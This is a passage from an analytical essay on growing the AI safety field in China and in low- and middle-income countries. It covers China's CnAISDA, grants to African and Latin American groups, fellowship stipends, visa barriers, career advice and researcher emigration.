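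Britain invited China to the Bletchley summit that November, despite objections, and China signed the summit's declaration, which warned of serious and even catastrophic harm. Britain and the United States announced their safety institutes at the summit, giving the Chinese experts a model to copy. In June 2024, Chinese speakers at BAAI's annual conference welcomed the idea of a Chinese institute. A month later, the Communist Party's leaders set a goal of creating a system for supervising AI safety, but didn't say which risks they meant.

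Several groups then competed to be China's AI safety institute. New institutes opened in Beijing and Shanghai, and more than one website was presented as the Chinese AI safety institute's. The state avoided choosing between them. CnAISDA, launched alongside the Paris AI summit in February 2025, is a network that includes Tsinghua, BAAI, Shanghai AI Laboratory and research bodies under the industry ministry. Its address and phone number are Tsinghua's. Fu Ying, a former vice minister of foreign affairs, wrote a newspaper article about the launch, but CnAISDA's website doesn't mention her.

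Its Chinese name puts "development" before "safety", while the English name reverses the order, which suits its main role of representing China abroad. It can meet other countries' institutes outside the UN system, although China usually prefers to negotiate within that system. It also gives its experts more prominence when they advise the government. Singer and colleagues saw few signs that it would test models itself, as the British institute does. Some of its members do test models, checking for political content and for whether the models help with dangerous chemicals, but the quality of these tests is sometimes unclear. In 2026 one member, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, invited companies to register for a new round of assessments, according to the newsletter ChinAI.

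Singer and colleagues think CnAISDA's leading experts are sincere, and that the government supports it mostly because China wants a part in international discussions. Logogram's *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* considers it plausible that some Chinese scientists speak about AI safety largely to join a global class of far-sighted scientists. Even this motive could be useful, because a scientist who has publicly warned of extinction would find it hard to tell a minister that the danger isn't real.

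#### From Paris to late 2026

Singer and colleagues proposed an early test of the association's domestic influence, based on how seriously China's leaders took frontier safety at the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2025 and whether firm commitments followed.

China's leaders have paid attention to AI safety. CnAISDA hosted the conference's first plenary session on the subject that year, according to Concordia AI's *Special Edition*. In 2026 President Xi Jinping attended for the first time and said that AI must remain safe, reliable and controllable. Firm commitments are harder to find. China's binding rules still mostly cover how AI applications affect their users, and CnAISDA still has no budget or staff of its own, according to ChinaTalk.

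An AI safety working group in TC260, a state standards body, may have more practical influence. Its chair, Zhou Bowen, also runs Shanghai AI Laboratory, which builds its own language models and studies their safety. He knows the technical problems first-hand, but he is helping to write standards for an industry his laboratory is part of.

### The estimate in hindsight

Lao Mein's number was probably reasonable for paid specialists, and it fits the other participant's estimate of about ten EA organisers, but it was a poor basis for predicting what would happen next. Lao Mein expected that, if nothing changed, there would still be no field in five years. Less than two years after that forecast, China had a state-backed counterpart to the British institute. The scientists and officials who built it would hardly have appeared in a search of EA forums.

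The advice to rely on technical researchers has proved sounder, although Chinese universities and state laboratories did most of the hiring. Lao Mein had also complained that some EA organisations would only hire safety researchers who promised never to work on making AI more powerful, a condition Chinese researchers found repugnant. Strictly applied, that rule would now exclude many people at BAAI and Shanghai AI Laboratory, which work on both safety and capabilities. A funder who shares Renan Araujo's worry about capabilities research might accept excluding them, but would have few other people in China to support.

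Lao Mein's complaint about jobs remains true. The ChinaTalk article describes meeting many talented people in Beijing who would have loved to work on AI safety full-time. The only openings were badly funded doctorates and a handful of posts, so for most of them it remained a hobby.

Foreign funders probably could not have changed this by paying for many local groups. Since 2016, the law has required overseas nonprofits to register an office or work through an approved Chinese partner, under the supervision of the public security authorities. One researcher found that many Chinese nonprofits that once got 80% to 90% of their money from abroad now got that share at home. When a reader asked how the government would respond to a well-funded safety project, Lao Mein guessed that the government would do nothing. That seems optimistic for anything large, though a small grant through a university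 might have been possible. Funders could also support Chinese researchers abroad, as the fellowship in Cape Town did.

Foreign ideas and contacts had more influence. Huang and Gao's use of Bostrom's book is direct evidence that Western writing on alignment reached people who advise the state. International meetings gave Chinese scientists allies and official recognition, and the British and American institutes gave them a model to imitate. Singer and colleagues regard this as a case of ideas spreading between political systems without a treaty. But governments and eminent scientists did much of this work, so it is little evidence for the value of student groups. Concordia's lectures and translations most resemble the outreach in other countries, but their separate effect is unknown. Researchers could ask the Chinese signatories of the 2023 statements when they first took the danger seriously,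 and what they had read or whom they had met by then.

China has also started recruiting abroad. In July 2026 it founded the World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai with 29 member countries, including Brazil, Indonesia, Ethiopia and Cameroon. China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026) reports that Xi promised developing countries 5,000 places in AI training over five years, or about 1,000 a year. By comparison, the scholarship in Buenos Aires has 15 places in its next round. How much of the Chinese training will deal with safety may depend on people like Xue and Zhou.

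## Money, visas and jobs

SPAR received 6,000 applications for its latest round, about five times the number of people working full-time on AI safety worldwide. Up to 2025 the field was adding a little over 200 people a year. Most people who finish an introductory course will therefore never get a job in the field, in Oxford as well as in Nairobi. But a British student at Oxford can more easily afford a few months of badly paid research, and can take a job in London without a visa.

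BAISH's figures suggest that about one in four people who took its courses in Buenos Aires went on to a fellowship or training elsewhere and one in 16 found a full-time job in the field, assuming everyone it has helped started with one of those courses. The others presumably went back to their degrees or kept the jobs they had.

### What the grants add up to

Coefficient Giving made most of its known grants to these communities under its old name, Open Philanthropy. Good Ventures, a foundation that funds many of these grants, also lists them. The table shows the published grants to EA and AI safety groups in low- and middle-income countries.

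| Recipient | Where | Date | Grant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cecil Abungu (ILINA) | Anglophone Africa | not given | $294,000 |
| Condor Camp | Brazil | June 2023 | $301,197 |
| AI Futures Fellowship | Mexico | not given | $390,155 |
| Condor Camp | Brazil | 2024 | $652,465 |
| Carreras con Impacto | Latin America | October 2024 | $189,000 |
| EA Nigeria | Nigeria | November 2024 | $9,293 |
| AI Safety Argentina | Argentina | March 2025 | $77,000 |
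| AI Safety South Africa | South Africa | by 2025 | $117,000 |

These eight grants total $2.03 million, of which $1.61 million went to Latin America and $420,000 to Africa. The grants with a known year total about $301,000 for 2023, $851,000 for 2024 and $77,000 for 2025. The 2025 total would be $194,000 if the South African grant also dates from that year.

The list is probably incomplete, and it leaves out money that reaches local groups through Kairos, CEA or EA Funds. It also excludes $110,000 that Open Philanthropy gave the Observatorio de Riesgos Catastróficos Globales, a group based in Spain, for AI policy work in the EU and Latin America. The list includes no AI safety group in Asia, but Good Ventures lists $150,000 for building an animal welfare community in the Philippines.

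The Brazilian researcher who mapped Latin America's AI safety work in 2026 believed that Open Philanthropy had spent roughly $800,000 on building the field there. It had spent at least $1.61 million, and Condor's two grants alone exceeded the researcher's estimate. Without them, the total would be $766,155, including the Observatorio's funding, so the researcher may have missed Condor's grants. Condor and the AI Futures Fellowship, which have both closed, received $1.34 million of the $1.61 million.

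Coefficient Giving's *Global Catastrophic Risks Opportunities* describes the fund that now pays for most of this work and says it has given more than $400 million in over 250 grants. The $2 million in the table is about 0.5% of that. The comparison is rough because the fund also supports academic research and work on other risks, and EA Nigeria's grant came from a different programme. Even if the table omits another $2 million, the share would be only about 1%, while about 7% of EA Survey respondents lived in LMICs.

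The gap has grown since June 2023, when BlueDot Impact received $388,890, not much more than Condor got that month. Fourteen months later BlueDot received almost $5 million, according to Good Ventures' *Showing grants tagged "Global Catastrophic Risks"*. Good Ventures' *MATS Research* (2025) recorded $2.32 million to extend the projects of one winter's scholars, and Open Philanthropy's *ERA AI Fellowships 2025* recorded $2.34 million for two British fellowship programmes and a conference. Each of these two grants is larger than the table's total. Open Philanthropy's *London Initiative for Safe AI* (2025) recorded another $1.65 million for a research centre, and Good Ventures' *Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator* (2025) recorded $1.04 million for technical training. Together these four grants are about 95 times what AI Safety Argentina received in 2025.

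Some of this money does help people in poorer countries. BlueDot teaches online, and MATS trained Iván Arcuschin, who went on to organise the scholarships in Buenos Aires. Established programmes also have mentors, whom a new group may not be able to find even with funding. A funder can reasonably give most of its money to these programmes.

It is harder to see why very small requests fail. AI Safety Nepal asked on Manifund for $5,527 to run a five-week course in person and $5,500 to mentor the best three to five projects for another three months. More than 70 people had applied for its first event within a week, but the group was still $8,118 short. AI Safety East Africa had asked for $5,000, and the cheapest version of the Indian course would have cost $6,710. Meeting all three needs would have cost $19,828, less than one fellow in Cape Town. Some volunteer groups will waste the money, but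 grants this small let a funder find out which ones without losing much.

Personal contacts help on a public platform too. Tzu Kit Chan, who had vouched for ILINA's founder, also vouched for the founder of AI Safety Nepal after mentoring her for six hours. Groups without such a contact can try an open call. Open Philanthropy's *Funding for work that builds capacity to address risks from transformative AI* invites applications from individuals and organisations, for part-time or full-time projects.

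Funders outside the EA movement have larger budgets but usually have other goals. Gates Foundation's *Axum Earth South Africa PTY LTD* (2024) records $1,394,194 over 11 months for a Johannesburg firm to bring together people who work on AI in the Global South. That is more than three times the total of all the African grants in the table. The work resembles field-building, but the money came from the foundation's global health division and was not specifically for safety. The British and Canadian money behind the African Hub in Cape Town does pay for safety work, but it comes from a programme meant to let experts in developing countries design their own solutions, according to fundsforNGOs' *South Africa Hosts Launch of Africa's AI Safety, Peace, and Security Hub* (2025). A group that mainly wants to teach people about misaligned AI would have to change its plans to get either kind of money.

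### Depending on one foreign donor

A group with one donor can lose all its funding at once, as happened to many projects when FTX collapsed. It can also lose its funding without a crisis, because many of these grants pay for one round of a programme and the funder may decide not to pay for another.

Open Philanthropy has sometimes given a final grant to an organisation it was going to stop funding. FABRIC, which runs educational camps, received an "exit grant" of $582,000, which Open Philanthropy said was enough for about a year. That gives an organisation time to look for other donors, or to close properly and tell its alumni where else to go. An exit grant for a group the size of BAISH would cost very little.

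A funder can also reduce the danger by insisting on a second donor. The organisers of the Cape Town fellowship explain in Manifund's *Fund a Fellow for the Cooperative AI Research Fellowship* that the Cooperative AI Foundation pledged $100,000 on condition that they raise another $35,000. They had $30,000 from another AI safety fund at the time. The $5,000 shortfall could have held up the pledge if the foundation had applied the condition strictly, but the organisers expected it to waive the condition.

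The Brazilian researcher also says that when American EA donors pay for nearly every safety programme in a region, local institutions worry about looking like branches of somebody else's project. This can trap a group that needs permanent university posts to become less dependent on foreign money, because that money makes the university hesitate to offer them.

The researcher gives no example of an institution that refused for this reason, and at least two universities have not refused. The University of Buenos Aires hosts the scholarships that Open Philanthropy paid for, and the University of Cape Town works with AI Safety South Africa. The Hub in Cape Town calls its approach decolonial but depends on money from London and Ottawa. So people may object less to foreign money than to foreigners choosing the subject. It would be easy to check the researcher's worry by asking deans who turned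 down a partnership for their reasons.

Local donors would help with both problems. Open Philanthropy gave $67,000 to a new service that advises very rich people in Hong Kong, Singapore and Nigeria on their giving. A Nigerian millionaire would have more standing in Abuja than a Californian foundation, but might well prefer to fund clinics or schools rather than AI safety.

### What a stipend buys

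Anthropic's fellowship, one of the best known, pays $3,850 a week. ILINA hopes to pay $12,000 for a whole fellowship, which an Anthropic fellow earns in a little over three weeks.

The two programmes differ in length and purpose. Anthropic's runs full-time for four months and pays more than $60,000 in total. Its fellows do technical research with the company's own researchers, and most can already program experiments when they arrive. ILINA gives recent graduates their first serious research project, often in law or policy. On its 2024 timetable of at least 20 hours a week for about three months, $12,000 would come to at most $50 an hour, compared with about $96 an hour at Anthropic for a 40-hour week. Living in Nairobi also costs much less than living in San Francisco or London, so the gap in living standards is smaller than the gap in weekly pay.

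If ILINA raised its stipend, it could fund fewer fellows. The $294,000 that Open Philanthropy gave Abungu would pay 58 stipends at the present rate of $5,000, but only 24 at $12,000. The better choice depends on who turns the fellowship down now. A graduate who lives with her parents may manage on $5,000, while one who pays her brothers' school fees may have to take an office job instead. If ILINA asked people why they decline, it might find that it could pay more to those who need it without raising the basic rate.

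The savings from holding a fellowship in a cheaper country may also be smaller than they appear. Good Ventures' *Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative* (2025) records $350,000 for up to 15 summer fellows in Massachusetts, or about $23,300 per fellow if every place was filled. The Cape Town organisers needed about $20,500 per fellow, only 12% less. The grant may not have covered all the American costs, and the programmes may differ in length, so the real saving could be larger. Still, price alone is a weak reason to choose Cape Town, and a better one is easier entry for people whose nationality makes it hard to enter the United States.

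### Passports

Applicants to Anthropic's fellowship must already have the right to work in the United States, Britain or Canada. A Kenyan programmer in Nairobi without that right can't apply, though she might be able to if she were already at an American university. Rules like this favour people who could afford to move abroad before anyone in AI safety knew of them.

A conference requires only a short visit, but the visitor usually has to convince an official that they will go home afterwards. This is difficult for young graduates with no steady job and little money saved, who make up much of EA Nigeria's membership.

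How hard it is to attend a conference in Europe depends heavily on nationality. In 2024, according to the European Commission, countries in the Schengen area, which covers most of the EU, refused nearly half of the short-stay visa applications made in Nigeria, about one in seven in India and about one in 20 in China. Brazilians, Argentines and Colombians don't need a visa for a short visit. Holding a conference in Abuja therefore removes a serious visa obstacle for attendees, while holding one in São Paulo mostly saves them money and lets them speak Portuguese.

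These rates describe tourists and business travellers as well as students. Conference guests may do better because they have an invitation and perhaps a travel grant, or worse because they are young. Many never apply, since the fee isn't refunded if they are refused. Organisers have mostly written about the problem in general terms. Yusuf, for example, reports that Nigerian graduates have trouble getting visas for training abroad. The larger fellowships and CEA could, with little work, publish much more useful figures on how many of the people they accepted needed a visa, how many were refused, and how many withdrew before getting a decision.

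Organisers have tried to get around visa barriers by holding regional conferences, running programmes online and choosing host countries that are easier to enter. The Cooperative AI Foundation gathered fellows in Cape Town, with mentors from universities and institutes in Singapore, Canada, Germany and the United States. If each fellow had gone to their mentor instead, a researcher from Sudan might have needed an American or German visa, though South Africa also has its own visa rules.

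This works for three months but doesn't help much with the next step, because most of the employers are still in London and California. Remote jobs would help, and a few may exist. *Technical AI Safety Grantmaker job at Open Philanthropy* (Great Kenyan Jobs, November 2025) listed a post on the funder's technical safety team as remote work in Nairobi. The team had made $40 million in grants the year before and expected to make more than $130 million in 2025. Job sites often copy advertisements without checking who may apply, so the post may not have been open to Kenyans. If it was, a successful applicant in Nairobi would have helped direct many times more money than all the grants in the table.

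### Career advice from the people concerned

EA members from India, Malaysia and Colombia have written a career guide for others in low- and middle-income countries. They recommend first building skills, qualifications and contacts. They argue that people in most fields are most productive between 40 and 50, so doing this early brings benefits for a long time. They particularly recommend improving professional English, because it gives access to the institutions and networks that hold much of the money and influence.

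They advise most readers to work on global problems instead of local ones. They say the most important problem in the world is unlikely to exist only in your own country, especially if your country isn't one of the poorest. They make exceptions for people with unusual local knowledge or contacts, and think the case for local work is stronger in India, China and Brazil, where it can reach hundreds of millions of people.

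They are cautious about founding local groups, because starting a reading group is easier than doing original research and so attracts many people who aren't suited to it. They are even more cautious about evaluating local charities, few of which provide the necessary data. EA Philippines nonetheless managed an evaluation. It began with charities that international evaluators already recommended, checked which ones worked in the country, and estimated that one vitamin A programme there was about 3.8 times as cost-effective as GiveDirectly's cash grants.

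Their best argument for local career advice is that foreign guides assume people had choices that many never had. Most Indian universities admit students by exam marks, and prestigious subjects require higher marks, so students often study what their marks allow instead of what interests them. An adviser in Bengaluru will know this, but one in Oxford may assume that someone with an engineering degree is interested in engineering.

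The advice to prepare for one's forties suits work on malaria better than work on AI. A 22-year-old in Ibadan who follows it will reach her most productive years in the late 2040s, and many people in AI safety expect the decisive period to come much sooner. If they are right, she should look for useful work now. But if she gives up her degree to do so and they are wrong, she will lose more than a richer student would, because she has less to fall back on. Skills that local employers also pay for, such as machine learning or law, are the safest compromise. The guide acknowledges that many people can't afford years of preparation and says funders should help.

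The suggestion to pursue a policy career at home has held up better. India has an AI safety institute, Kenya sends officials to the international network of such institutes, and governments across Africa are writing AI strategies. Immigration rules favour local applicants for government jobs, since a ministry in Nairobi will usually hire a Kenyan. Few of these jobs deal mainly with catastrophic risk, but an official who understands it may be useful when it comes up.

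### People who leave

A reader of the guide observed that thriving communities outside the main centres often get advice from a few compatriots who left to work for EA organisations. By this account, someone who wants a strong group in Bogotá might do better to take a job like that first and advise the group afterwards.

Some people who trained at foreign institutions, such as Arcuschin and Abungu, have organised research programmes for people at home. But emigrants who help are easier to notice than those who don't, and Gelves still has no experienced co-director in Bogotá.

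Research on other professions suggests a more hopeful possibility, that if a qualification can lead to a job abroad, more people will study for it and some of them will stay. The economists Abarcar and Theoharides found that when the United States admitted more foreign nurses, nursing schools in the Philippines expanded, and about nine additional nurses qualified for each one who left. A smaller share of candidates passed the licensing exam, but the country still ended up with more nurses than it would otherwise have had.

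AI safety is unlikely to follow this pattern soon. Filipino nursing schools could charge fees and grow, and local hospitals could employ graduates who didn't emigrate. But a student in Bogotá who trains for AI safety and doesn't get a job abroad has almost no specialised employers at home. Her machine learning skills will still be useful to a Colombian bank, so Colombia may benefit from her training even if AI safety doesn't.

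The lack of jobs also weakens the complaint that emigration drains the field. If a good researcher stays in Colombia and takes a job at a bank, AI safety loses her anyway, whereas in London she can at least do the work and mentor others online. The complaint is stronger for organisers, who can't meet a dean in Bogotá in person or find their group a new room from London. A group run by two volunteers may not survive the loss of one.

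This is a reason to pay organisers to stay, which needn't cost much at first. Longterm Wiki (2026) records that the Long-Term Future Fund granted Benjamin Sturgeon four months' salary for his own research and coordinating reading groups, projects and hackathons in South Africa. The organisation he helped to lead later won $251,000 from Open Philanthropy and the British government. He might have stayed without the grant, and one success proves little, but funding a few more such salaries would show whether this one was luck.

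Paying for researchers to visit home may achieve more than trying to keep them from leaving. Colombians working abroad could spend a few weeks a year in Bogotá, giving technical teams there the in-person help they lacked, in Spanish and without needing a visa.
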